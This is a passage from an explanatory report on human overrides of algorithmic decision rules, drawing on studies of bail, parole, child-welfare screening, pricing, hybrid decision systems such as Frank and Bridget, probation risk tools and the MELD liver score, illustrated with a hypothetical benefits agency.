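Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied the effect of supervision directly. Powell works for the agency that supervises parolees in the state of Georgia. The agency's tool scores each person from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialised for 9 and 10. Parole officers can choose a stricter or more lenient level than the tool recommends. The study covers 8,352 people who left prison on parole between 2013 and 2015 and whose scores were next to a boundary between levels. People on either side of a boundary should be fairly similar.

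| | Officer followed the tool | Stricter override | More lenient override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parolees | 6,157 | 1,254 | 941 |
| Average earlier felony arrests | 5.61 | 5.08 | 6.24 |
| Average earlier drug arrests | 1.89 | 1.26 | 2.02 |
| Average earlier property arrests | 2.18 | 1.88 | 2.45 |
| Average earlier violent convictions | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| New arrest within three years | 62% | 55% | 63% |

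Assamidanov and Powell estimate that stricter overrides reduced the share of people with a new arrest by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points, depending on which other differences they adjusted for. More lenient overrides had no significant effect. They conclude that officers used supervision well in both kinds of override, since the lenient ones saved staff time without leading to more crime.

The benefit of stricter overrides is uncertain because the officers chose whom to override. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers pick people who are more likely to reoffend, so the true benefit is probably even larger than their estimate. However, the table shows that people with stricter overrides had more violent convictions but fewer earlier arrests for felonies, drugs and property crime. Someone with many earlier drug and property arrests may well be more likely to be arrested again, so the strict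 group might have had fewer new arrests even without extra supervision. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences like these, but they couldn't adjust for what the officers knew that was not in the files.

Assamidanov and Powell report that parolees were assigned to officers at random. Their main estimate doesn't take advantage of this, because it compares overridden parolees with everyone else rather than comparing the parolees of strict officers with those of lenient ones.

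Even if the extra supervision worked, it may have worked equally well for anyone near the boundary. To show that the officers had good judgement, researchers would need evidence that the people the officers chose benefited more than others with the same score would have. The result for lenient overrides is more reassuring. Parolees who received them had longer records than those for whom officers followed the tool, yet almost the same share had a new arrest.

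### Call workers and a software fault

A software fault at the Allegheny County hotline created a test that would have been unethical to run on purpose. After the tool went live, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so call workers saw incorrect scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 calls up to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. Most of the errors were small.

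Workers sent 66% of all calls displayed with a "mandatory screen-in" label for investigation, compared with 57% of those where the label appeared only because of an error. This is evidence that they could detect some mistakes, although they still followed most of the false labels.

Workers did much better when the tool underrated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the rest. Calls that should have carried the mandatory label were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

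The investigations suggest that the workers had good reasons for this. Among investigated calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the county opened a case and provided services for more than half of those with underrated risk, compared with 15% of the others. As with bail, nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the calls that workers screened out.

In this study, an incorrect score is one that differs from the score the tool should have displayed. The results show that workers could partly make up for missing data, but not that they could improve on the tool when it was working properly. The workers were also unusually well equipped to spot the fault, because they could see the correct records in the county's data system and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts helped, and question whether people who start work after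 a tool is in place would do as well.

The same researchers describe a similar accident in Maryland, which Bushway and colleagues studied. Officials there had miscalculated the recommended sentences for some offenders. Judges tended to follow mistakenly low recommendations for violent offences, but they discounted mistakenly high ones. It is unclear how many of these errors the judges noticed, and they may simply have preferred shorter sentences.

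### Firms and clinics

Selective labels are less of a problem for a retailer than for a bail court, because a product makes a profit or a loss whichever way a manager decides. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020, discussed by De-Arteaga and colleagues in a follow-up to their hotline study) ran a field experiment on how profit changes when automotive merchants can override a data-driven tool. They concluded that organisations need to reconsider the value of giving managers this power. The effect may differ between groups of cases, however. Past sales would be a poor guide to demand for a product that is still gaining popularity, so a merchant's knowledge of the market might add more there.

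Other studies of firms suggest that overrides help in some cases and hurt in others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) on store managers who changed automated stock orders. The managers considered in-store handling costs, which the tool ignored. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2019) studied price quotes between businesses and found that people could add value when a quote had unique or complicated features. In both settings, though, letting people override the system in every case could lower overall performance.

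Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who often overrode the recommendations made worse hires, according to Angelova and colleagues. In the bail study, by contrast, good and bad judges overrode the tool about equally often. A high override rate may therefore be a sign of poor decisions in some workplaces but not in others. Comparing managers can also mislead, since some may override often only because they have unusual jobs to fill.

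Angelova and colleagues also mention two studies of doctors who depart from medical guidelines, which are rules set by experts. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) looked at guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the departures, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. They may know something that the guidelines leave out, or they may just be more willing to trust their own judgement, so this is fairly weak evidence that departures are wise.

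### Differences between groups

Overrides can affect some groups more than others even if the rule treats them alike. In Ontario, their use varied with gender, race and type of offence. In Georgia, 65% of the parolees with stricter overrides were Black and 93% were men, compared with 57% and 86% of those for whom officers followed the tool. These raw differences are a reason to look further, but they don't establish bias, because the parolees with stricter overrides also had more violent convictions.

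De-Arteaga and colleagues report that Albright (2019) found a wider gap in pretrial detention between Black and white defendants in Kentucky after judges began using a risk tool. Part of the increase arose because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and the rest because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied judges in Virginia who had a risk tool to help with sentencing. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures from the tool, while Black defendants received longer sentences.

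Allegheny County had neither problem. In their follow-up, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' overrides differed by families' race or socioeconomic status. Disparities in who was investigated were about the same after the county adopted the tool as before. They were also substantially smaller than they would have been if the county had followed the tool alone, because workers relied on factors other than the score. An agency that made only the second comparison would conclude that its staff were reducing disparities, and would miss that the disparities were about as large as before it adopted the tool.

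In the bail study, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the tool among defendants with the same risk of misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer, so the court did not generally have to choose between accuracy and fairness. Judges' reactions to unrelated violent crimes were especially unequal. After one of these cases, release rates for non-white defendants fell by 10 percentage points.

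### Why the results differ

Overrides tended to help when people knew something substantial that the rule had missed, such as a family's true history or the unusual features of a contract. But an agency can't assume that an override is sound just because the reviewer had extra information. In the bail study, the good and bad judges read the same kind of report, and most of the judges made worse decisions because of the additional facts.

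Some mistakes are also easier to see than others. At the hotline, the tool used the wrong facts, and a worker could look up the right ones during the call. In bail and parole, the facts are usually correct and the question is what a person will do next. Judges may not find out for months whether they were right about someone they released, and they never find out whether they were right about the people they jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly say that people can be expected to notice when a computer mislabels a dog as a cat, but are less reliable at judging which defendants will appear in court.

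This explanation fits the contrast between the hotline and the correctional studies well. It also suggests that reviewers at the invented benefits agency would be better at noticing an error in an applicant's recorded income than at predicting how long the applicant will stay out of work. It doesn't explain why some bail judges beat the tool, because those judges were also making forecasts.

Differences in skill best explain that, since the same judges tended to do well in both halves of the study. There is much less evidence that skill explains why results were better in one setting than another. Nobody has compared bail judges with hotline workers on the same task, and most of the other studies report averages that could hide a skilled minority. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts, but they didn't test whether this would turn a poor judge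 into a good one.

Some overrides may also serve aims that the researchers did not measure. This is a weak defence of the bail judges, because the law allows them to consider only misconduct. It is much more plausible in sentencing, where a judge may also care about punishment and deterrence. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that following the Virginia tool in every case would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. Whether the judges were wrong to depart from it depends partly on how one weighs those two results. The store managers who considered handling costs also had a legitimate aim that their tool did not include.

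Some unmeasured aims, such as avoiding blame, are harder to defend. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges have less to fear from a mistake if they can point to a recommendation. The same motive could account for Ontario's lopsided overrides, because an assessor who lowers a risk level gives up that protection. But it can't explain all overrides. Judges in the bail study released more than half of the people the tool recommended detaining, even though they had no recommendation to point to if one of those releases went wrong.

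## Choosing where each rule comes from and which rules can be overruled

The mistakes that an override can correct depend largely on where the rule came from. An organisation can fit a rule to the outcomes of past cases, adopt a policy that experts have written, or fit a rule to the experts' past decisions. Many organisations combine these sources, so they also have to decide which rule prevails when two conflict and which rules a reviewer may overrule.

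### Outcomes, written policy and past decisions

The risk tools used in bail and parole predict outcomes such as a new arrest. The benefits agency could build a similar rule by having auditors check which past recipients really qualified and fitting a model to their findings. Such a model can find patterns that nobody had noticed, and the research since Meehl suggests that it would usually predict at least as well as the reviewers. Because of selective labels, though, it would have little data on the types of applicant that the agency usually refuses. It would also leave out any fact outside the record and keep applying old patterns after circumstances had changed.

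Overrides of this kind of rule work best when a reviewer knows that the record is wrong or incomplete, for example because the applicant lost a job last week. They do little to fill the gaps that selective labels leave, because reviewers also haven't seen what happens when the agency pays the applicants whose outcomes are missing.

A written policy needs no data, so it can cover situations that have never arisen. It can also settle a question of value, such as whether families with children should come first. It goes wrong when its wording covers more or less than its purpose requires, as the restaurant's ban on dogs does, and an override can then serve the purpose in a single case. Some written policies contain untested forecasts. An agency might tell reviewers to refuse anyone who has moved house twice in a year because it believes such people tend to hide income. If that belief is false,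 overrides could correct the wrong refusals only one applicant at a time, so the agency should drop the policy.

In judgmental bootstrapping, analysts build a rule from past cases by predicting what the expert decided rather than how each case turned out. The resulting formula weighs the recorded facts roughly as the expert does, but consistently, so it removes the random part of the expert's judgement. The method also avoids missing labels, because every past case has a decision, including the cases of people the agency refused. However, a mistake that the expert makes regularly becomes part of the rule, and the same expert is unlikely to correct it with an override. Overrides are more useful when a case has an unusual feature that the expert would consider but the record omits.

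### A model of each salesperson

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, tried this approach at an American company that sells metal to other businesses. The company has no price catalogue, so its salespeople price each request themselves. The researchers collected 139,869 pricing decisions by 17 salespeople over 16 months and fitted a separate formula to each person's decisions. The formula predicts the margin:

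margin = (price − cost) / price

The model uses facts such as the weight of the order, the cost of the metal, whether the metal needs cutting and how often the client buys. A version fitted to all the salespeople together explained 67% of the variation in mathematically transformed margins. The fit did not take into account whether clients accepted the prices. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer did not try to calculate the most profitable price, because that would have required strong assumptions about demand and they thought the sales team would be wary of a black box.

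They then ran an experiment for eight working days, covering 2,075 quotes with 4,142 lines (a line is one product within a quote). The salesperson first entered a price without help. The company then randomized each quote, with a 60% chance that the salesperson would get an email showing the price from his or her own model. The salesperson could accept that price, keep the original or enter another. For the remaining quotes, the email showed only the price already entered and offered a chance to change it. This was sensible because a second look alone might improve prices.

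Average gross profit was $105.11 per line with the recommendation and $94.16 without it, which the researchers report as an 11% gain. They calculate that this added over $26,000 during the experiment and would add more than $1.4 million over a year. The gain came from winning more orders. Clients accepted 50.2% of the lines with a recommendation and 43.3% of those without, while profit on the accepted lines did not differ significantly.

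The recommendations probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* (Karlinsky Shichor, 2018), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, estimated the gain at $9.53 per line. Salespeople moved their price towards the model's in only 19.5% of the lines where they could see it, and did the same in 14.1% of the lines where they couldn't. This difference is small for an 11% gain. Clients also accepted more of the lines whose price the salesperson had left alone, 51.9% against 45.4%. That could partly reflect which lines the salespeople chose to change, or a better price on another line in the same quote, but some of it may well be luck.

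To find out which quotes are better left to a person, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer estimated how clients would respond to different prices and simulated 11,621 quotes they had not used to build the models.

| Who sets the price | Expected profit | Compared with salespeople |
|---|---|---|
| Salespeople, for every quote | $2,417,149 | – |
| Their models, for every quote | $2,536,058 | +4.9% |
| Either, depending on the quote | $2,606,208 | +7.8% |

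In the last row, another model predicts whether the salesperson or the pricing model will earn more on each quote. It gave 68% of the quotes to the pricing models and 32% to the salespeople. Salespeople tended to do better on quotes with several products or an unusually high or low weight or cost. Karlinsky Shichor's earlier analysis also favoured human judgement for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. These results depend on estimates of demand, so they are less certain than the experiment's result.

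The researchers also simulated a simpler arrangement that keeps the salesperson's price only when it is far from the model's. This raised expected profit by 6.7% compared with the salespeople's own pricing. Small departures from the model's price were apparently mostly noise, while large ones more often reflected something the salesperson knew. Full automation added $14.85 per quote for salespeople whom the chief executive rated as less expert, and $5.21 for the more expert group. Giving some quotes back to the salespeople added a further $3.42 for the less expert group and $9.17 for the more expert group.

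Anyone who builds a model to copy experts has to decide which of the experts' habits to include. The salespeople tended to price lower than the models of them did until they reached their monthly bonus target, apparently to close more deals. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer left progress towards the target out of the models. When they tested a version that included it, expected profit fell below what the salespeople would have earned on their own.

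At the benefits agency, a separate model of each of the 20 reviewers would make each reviewer more consistent but preserve the differences between strict and lenient reviewers. A single model of all their decisions would remove those differences. In the pricing study, a model that partly pooled the salespeople's decisions earned slightly more than separate models did. The agency has a stronger reason to pool, because two applicants with the same record should get the same answer.

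### How Frank checks a decision

Frank is an experimental program that combines written rules with a model of the user's own decisions. Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia (2024), in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*, built it on an existing method called skeptical learning, in which a model learns from a person's decisions and questions those that look wrong. They added a supervisor, such as a senior doctor, who writes rules for the user. Frank handles each case as follows:

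1. The user decides the case, and a decision tree (a model that works through a series of questions about the record) separately predicts an answer.
2. Frank checks whether one of the supervisor's rules covers the case. If so, the rule's answer becomes final, whatever the user decided.
3. If no rule applies, Frank looks for earlier cases with identical records, ignoring one sensitive attribute such as sex. If the user decided those cases differently, he or she must either change the new decision or keep it and change the old ones. If the decisions match, the new one stands.
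4. If there are no such earlier cases, and the user and the tree disagree, Frank calculates how doubtful the user's decision is. Above a set threshold, it proposes the tree's answer and offers an explanation. The user can accept or refuse. If there is no disagreement, or not enough doubt, the user's decision stands.
5. Frank updates the tree with the final decision, so that the tree gradually comes to predict what this user will decide.
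6. After a set number of cases, Frank compares how often each group has received the favourable answer. If there is a gap, it suggests earlier decisions that the user might change to reduce it.

Users must follow the supervisor's rules. The check against earlier cases requires them to be consistent but lets them choose which answer to apply. They can overrule the tree when it disagrees with them, and they can reject the suggestions about group differences. Frank runs the checks in order and skips the rest once one of those in steps 2 to 4 has settled a case. As a result, the tree is never used to challenge a supervisor's rule, and the group check can't reopen decisions that came from a supervisor's rule or from the comparison with earlier cases.

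The doubt in step 4 is a difference between two products:

doubt = (tree's confidence in its own answer × tree's track record) − (tree's confidence in the user's answer × user's track record)

The tree and the user each have a track record for each answer, which is the share of their past proposals of that answer that became final. Suppose a benefits reviewer wants to grant a claim, but the tree gives 70% confidence to a refusal and 30% to a grant. In the past, 80% of the tree's refusals and 90% of the reviewer's grants became final. The doubt is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.29. In the experiments, Frank objected when the doubt was above 0.05, so it would object here. The user's track record starts at 1 and the tree's at 0, which prevents objections before the tree has learned anything.

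This measure has a serious weakness because it records whether an answer became final, not whether it was correct. A user who refuses every objection will have a nearly perfect track record. Frank can flag when users depart from their usual practice, but it can't measure whether that practice was any good.

### Frank's results with simulated users

Mazzoni and colleagues tested Frank on simulated users, with 2,000 cases from each of three public data sets on granting credit, predicting reoffending and awarding promotions. One simulated user always gave the recorded correct answer, a second was right 75% of the time and a third answered at random. The table shows the simulated users' accuracy when they accepted or refused the tree's objections at random. The figure before each arrow is for ordinary skeptical learning, which has objections but none of Frank's other checks, and the figure after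 it is for Frank. They turned off the supervisor's rule for the reoffending data.

| Simulated user | Credit | Reoffending | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 89% → 80% | 80% → 66% | 95% → 91% |
| Right 75% of the time | 74% → 77% | 65% → 58% | 82% → 86% |
| Coin toss | 55% → 57% | 50% → 54% | 70% → 82% |

The extra checks mostly made the weaker users more accurate and always made the perfect user less accurate. The coin-tosser's improvement on promotions is less impressive than it looks, because only 8% of people in that data set were promoted, so always answering "no" would be right 92% of the time. Accuracy is also an awkward standard for a fairness check, since the recorded answers may reflect discrimination. In the credit data, when the perfect user refused every objection, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable decisions was 21 percentage points with ordinary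 skeptical learning and 3 points with Frank.

The experiments strongly support letting users refuse a learned model's objections. With ordinary skeptical learning on the reoffending data, the perfect user kept 100% accuracy by refusing every objection and fell to 52% by accepting them all. Explanations did not solve this problem. One simulated user, who compared the examples Frank offered in support of each objection, accepted 94% of the objections and had an accuracy of 53% on the reoffending data. A user choosing at random accepted about half and had an accuracy of 60% on the same data.

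The supervisor's rules did little good. On the reoffending data, the researchers tried a rule that gave the same answer for everyone with at least one earlier offence. With only this check switched on, the perfect user's accuracy fell from 100% to 65%, while the coin-tosser's rose from 50% to 54%. The tree also learned from the rule's answers as if they were the user's, which lowered its accuracy on new cases from 69% to 61% when it was trained with the perfect user.

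### Passing command between a person and a model

With Frank, the user has to decide every case, which takes as much time as working without a model. *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti, 2024) proposes a related system, Bridget, in which the model can take over most of the decisions and later hand them back to the user.

Bridget starts with the person in command, deciding every case. The model objects in much the same way as in Frank, but its measure of doubt gives recent decisions more weight than old ones. The model's early mistakes therefore count for less as it improves, and the measure can respond to changes in the person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives reason to expect such changes. It identifies nine data labellers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their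 sessions, although they had passed the official attention checks.

The model takes command only if three conditions hold: it has seen more than a set number of cases, its recent track record is above a threshold, and the person agrees. From then on it decides each case unless its belief in its own answer is too low, where

belief = model's confidence in its answer × model's recent track record

If the model's belief is below a threshold, Bridget passes the case to the person, whose decision is final. It also sends the person some of the other cases at random, so that they don't come to rely on the model too much. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the person would receive about a fifth of the cases that met the threshold. The model learns only from cases that the person decides.

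Bridget alerts the person if low belief has caused more than a set number of these referrals, or if the model's recent track record falls below a threshold. Either could mean that the cases have changed and the model is out of date. The person can then take command again.

While the model is in command, nobody can override most of its decisions, because nobody sees them in time. *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* (2026) makes this criticism of machine-led systems in general, since the machine chooses when to consult the person, who has a largely passive role. Bridget's random checks reduce the problem but don't remove it. The test for handing over command is also questionable, because it measures how closely the model matches the person. A benefits agency that relied on this test could hand its work to a model that reproduces a reviewer's mistakes,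 so the agency would need to check the model against audited cases first.

Mazzoni and colleagues described Bridget without testing it. A master's thesis at the University of Pisa, *BRIDGET* (2026), has since built a version that accounts for human fatigue and tested it with simulated experts. Neither shows how real reviewers would behave. Reviewers might well agree to hand over command simply because they are busy.

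### A benefit claim with two layers

The benefits agency could use a simpler design with two layers. Suppose the law requires twelve months of continuous residence and an income below a certain limit. The agency checks residence first, and no reviewer may waive that condition. For applicants who pass, a learned rule estimates the risk that their income is over the limit, and the agency refuses anyone with a risk above 50%. A reviewer may overrule this refusal but must give reasons.

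One applicant has lived in the country for fourteen months and works irregular hours for two cleaning firms. She passes the residence check, but the learned rule estimates her risk at 62%, so the agency initially decides to refuse her the benefit. The reviewer then finds a letter showing that one of the jobs ended in March, although the record still includes wages from it. The reviewer phones the firm to confirm this, then grants the benefit and gives the letter and the call as reasons.

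If she had lived in the country for only nine months, the letter would make no difference, and the agency wouldn't need to calculate a risk score. But a reviewer who may not waive the residence condition should still be able to correct the facts. If the agency recorded the wrong arrival date and her passport shows that she came fourteen months ago, correcting the date lets the agency apply the condition properly. Frank's procedure has no step for this. It applies the supervisor's rule to the record as it stands, so a user who notices a wrong date can't act on it.

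The applicant who spent three of the twelve months in a hospital abroad is a harder case. Whether a hospital stay interrupts "continuous residence" depends on what the law means, so 20 reviewers shouldn't each decide it separately. The agency could seek a legal ruling and, if the law permits, add an exception rule for such stays. In the meantime, reviewers have to let the refusal stand, even if they think it is absurd.

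The two layers improve the agency's figures only slightly. Suppose its reviewers make 800 overrides with a hit rate of 40%, and 60 of these are legally mistakes because they pay people who fail the residence condition. Blocking them leaves 740 overrides, of which 320 are correct, so the hit rate rises to 43% and the agency's accuracy rises from 83.4% to 84.0%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the agency would still do better with no overrides.

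### Whether written rules belong above learned ones

The best reason to let a written rule override a learned one is that prediction can't settle some questions. The legislature decides how long people must live in the country before they can claim a benefit. If a model showed that people with nine months' residence are just as poor as those with twelve, that would be a good argument for changing the law, but the agency would still have to follow it. A binding condition also guards against reviewers' past bad habits. If they used to waive the residence condition for applicants they liked, a model fitted to their decisions could learn to favour similar people.

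Written rules are also useful where a model has no outcomes to learn from, for example because courts never release people arrested for murder. But a rule against release also prevents anyone from finding out whether it is too strict. If reviewers may overrule the rule, the agency can see what happens without it in at least some cases.

The case for putting written rules on top of a learned model is much weaker when the rule is a forecast, because making an expert's prediction compulsory doesn't make it more accurate. In the Frank experiment, the rule about earlier offences overruled a user who was always right, and it also made the underlying model worse. Mazzoni and colleagues therefore advise supervisors to write binding rules only for very limited and specific cases, and to avoid overlap between them.

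The "mandatory screen-in" label in Allegheny County also depends on a forecast. Workers screened out 43% of the calls that the software fault had falsely labeled. If the label had been binding, every family in those calls would have been investigated.

An agency should therefore reserve the top layer for rules that would still have authority if they predicted nothing, such as the residence condition. The policy of refusing people who have moved house twice doesn't belong there, because its only justification is that such people tend to hide income. The agency could test that claim by having auditors investigate a random sample of the people refused under the policy. Until it does, reviewers should be free to overrule the policy.

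## Setting who may override, in which direction and how far

How much power reviewers have to overrule a learned refusal depends on the restrictions the benefits agency sets. The agency could accept any reason for an override or only those on a list. It could let one reviewer act alone, or require a supervisor or a panel to agree. It could allow overrides in both directions or only one, and limit how far or how often reviewers depart from the rule. All these restrictions stop some good overrides as well as some bad ones.

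### Free override or listed grounds

Reviewers who may depart from the rule for any reason can act on facts that nobody foresaw, such as a broken leg, and also on impressions. A list of permitted grounds should keep the impressions out, but it will exclude some decisive facts that its writers didn't think of. In the earlier example, the agency's accuracy would rise from 83.4% to 85.8% if it accepted only overrides that rest on new documents.

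That gain depends on choosing a ground that picks out the better overrides, which is difficult. US federal probation officers assess the people they supervise with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which combines 15 factors into a score from 0 to 18 and assigns one of four risk levels. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) studied 259,571 people whom officers assessed between 2012 and 2017. (Lowenkamp had also helped to validate the tool.) The courts' policy let officers override the risk level for four groups: people convicted of sex offences, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with extensive criminal records. Officers could also make discretionary overrides for other reasons if they gave a full written justification. A supervisor had to approve both kinds.

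| | Sex-offence ground | Other listed grounds | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 12,321 | 1,931 | 13,228 |
| Share of overridden low-risk people moved straight to the top level | 90% | 29% | 14% |
| Arrested within two years | 13.6% | 23.8% | 15.0% |

Police arrested 18.9% of everyone in the study within two years. The sex-offence ground moved thousands of people to the top risk level although, as a group, they were less likely than average to be arrested again. All three kinds of override made the risk levels worse at predicting arrests, the sex-offence ground most of all. Once a ground is on a list, officers can apply it to everyone it describes, which turns it into a rule about a group. This one rested on an untested forecast. Officials doubted that a general tool could predict reoffending by people convicted of sex offences, but later research found that it could.

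The policy can be partly defended. Arrests for any offence are a poor measure if officers were mainly concerned about a rare but very serious crime, and close supervision may have prevented some arrests. The courts have since changed the policy, and officers must now complete a thorough background investigation before assigning these people a level.

The list also did little to restrain officers' use of discretionary overrides. Over half of the reasons officers gave concerned factors the tool already measured, most often drug or alcohol problems. An officer who raises someone's level for a factor already in the score counts it twice. Another 36% of the discretionary overrides concerned matters that belonged under the listed grounds. Cohen and colleagues suspect that officers felt a tick-box restricted their professional judgement and preferred to write long accounts.

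A benefits agency could avoid some of this by defining the grounds for an override in relation to the rule. For example, it could require a reviewer to show either that a recorded fact is wrong or that a checkable fact is missing from the record. This would still allow overrides in broken-leg cases, but not when a reviewer simply thinks the rule should give irregular work more weight.

### One person, a supervisor or a panel

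Requiring a second signature should catch overrides that rest on a bad mood or a misreading. Suppose a supervisor at the agency reviews all 800 proposed overrides, of which 320 are right and 480 wrong, and approves 80% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. The agency then makes 256 correct overrides and 240 mistaken ones, and its accuracy rises from 83.4% to 85.2%, slightly better than with no overrides. But 64 people who qualify don't receive a benefit that their reviewer wanted to grant, and someone has to read 800 files a second time.

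The gain from supervisor review disappears if the supervisor approves nearly everything. In federal probation, supervisors approved thousands of overrides that double-counted factors already in the score. Cohen and colleagues don't report how many requests the supervisors refused, so review may have stopped some even weaker ones. But a supervisor who reads only the officer's justification will probably repeat the officer's mistake, and has the same reason to fear blame if someone commits a serious crime.

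A panel can judge requests more accurately than one reviewer if its members judge separately. If three reviewers each have a 70% chance of judging a request correctly, and their errors are unrelated, a majority of them will be right 78% of the time. With five such reviewers, this rises to 84%. Real panels gain less because their members usually read the same file and have similar training. Panels also take up several people's time and delay decisions, and the delay matters much more for an emergency payment than for a yearly allowance.

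### One direction or both

If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful grant, the break-even hit rate is 25% for overrides that grant a benefit and 75% for those that take one away. Few of the agency's reviewers would reach 75%, so the agency might reasonably let them overturn only refusals.

Lenient overrides are also easier to check afterwards, because auditors can follow up the people whom the agency pays. But if reviewers may override only in the lenient direction, they cannot reverse the rule's wrongful grants, even with plain evidence of fraud, and their overrides can only increase total spending.

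Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline restricts overrides in the opposite direction. A worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen out a call labeled "mandatory", but needs no approval to investigate a call that has no label. Whether investigating is the more cautious choice is debatable, because an investigation may protect the child but is also a serious intrusion on the family.

Staff who are allowed to override in both directions may still override mostly in one. Federal officers could raise or lower a person's level, but more than 99% of their overrides raised it. Overrides don't always go mostly upward, though. Cohen and colleagues describe a Canadian study by Guay and Parent (2018) in which assessors lowered the level in 144 cases and raised it in 93. An organisation that wants downward overrides probably has to protect the people who make them, for instance by having a second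 person share the decision.

### A limit on size

The best-known evidence on small adjustments comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. They asked people to forecast school students' percentile scores on a standardised mathematics test, and paid them more for accurate forecasts. Participants learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose between using the model's forecasts and using their own for all the students they would see.

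In the first experiment, 32% of people chose the model if they had to use its forecasts unchanged. About three quarters chose it if they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or if they could change half of the forecasts freely. In a second experiment, 47% chose a model they couldn't change and around 70% chose one they could adjust, with little difference between limits of 2, 5 and 10 percentiles. People seemed to want some control but to care much less about how much they had. Those who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts on average, because more of them used it.

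Two later teams repeated the test. *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could slightly change its output. Letting them influence its inputs helped much less. Another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) reproduced the original effect only partly, and with difficulty.

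These experiments show that a little freedom to adjust a model's forecasts can make people more willing to use it, but not that the adjustments were any good. Many employers can require their staff to start from the rule, so for them the main benefit of allowing adjustments would be less resentment or evasion. The participants were forecasting for strangers in a short online or laboratory task, so it's unclear how long a token adjustment would satisfy a professional.

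A size limit can also block the most valuable overrides. The applicant with two cleaning jobs had an estimated risk of 62%. A reviewer who could lower it by only 10 points would leave her at 52%, still above the agency's limit of 50%, even though her letter proved the record was wrong. A broken leg also calls for either a large change or none. At the metal company, a size limit would have blocked the salespeople's large departures from the model, which were more often worth keeping than the small ones.

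Federal probation suggests the opposite. A one-level limit on overrides would have stopped officers from moving about 5,000 people whom the tool rated low-risk straight to the highest level because of a sex offence. Limiting the size of overrides seems most useful when people make large changes out of general caution, and least useful when they can point to a specific fact. A limit is also hard to apply when a rule can only grant or refuse.

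### A limit on frequency

The developers of some correctional tools suggest that assessors override no more than 10% of assessments, or perhaps 2% to 3%. Cohen and colleagues mention these figures but know of no research that establishes the best rate. Under federal policy, overrides should be fairly rare, and officers overrode 10.6% of assessments.

A cap reduces the damage from bad overrides but doesn't by itself make overrides better. If the benefits agency allowed 300 overrides a year, or 3% of cases, and the reviewers kept the same 40% hit rate, accuracy would be 84.4%. That is higher than 83.4% but below the 85% that the rule achieves alone. If the cap made reviewers save their overrides for cases with documents, the hit rate would be 60% and accuracy would reach 85.6%.

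A fixed allowance of overrides harms applicants whose cases come up after a reviewer has used it up. If each reviewer gets 15, one who uses them all on unusual cases in the spring would have none left to correct a clear mistake in November. An agency could instead treat a high override rate as a reason to examine both the reviewer's cases and the rule.

Very tight limits may also lead officers to use their discretion covertly. Cohen and colleagues warn that if the courts banned overrides, officers might supervise low-risk people more closely than their level required, or manipulate the scores to get the level they wanted. They therefore recommend keeping overrides but using them sparingly.

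### Exceptions to the liver score

American organ allocation has two kinds of exception that sit near opposite ends of these choices. Patients who need a liver wait in an order that depends mainly on the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, a score that estimates how likely a patient is to die within three months without a transplant. MELD is a learned rule. Malinchoc, Kamath and colleagues (2000), in *A Model to Predict Poor Survival in Patients Undergoing Transjugular Intrahepatic Portosystemic Shunts*, followed 231 patients who had an operation to relieve pressure in the veins around the liver. They used a survival regression to find which facts best predicted early death. Later researchers found that a version using three blood tests also worked for other patients with liver disease, and the United States began allocating livers by it in 2002:

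MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver clears, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.2 scores 4.2 + 4.5 + 1.7 + 6.4, or about 17. Scores run from 6 to 40, and sicker patients score higher and get priority. The version in use from 2023 also includes sodium, albumin (a protein the liver makes) and the patient's sex.

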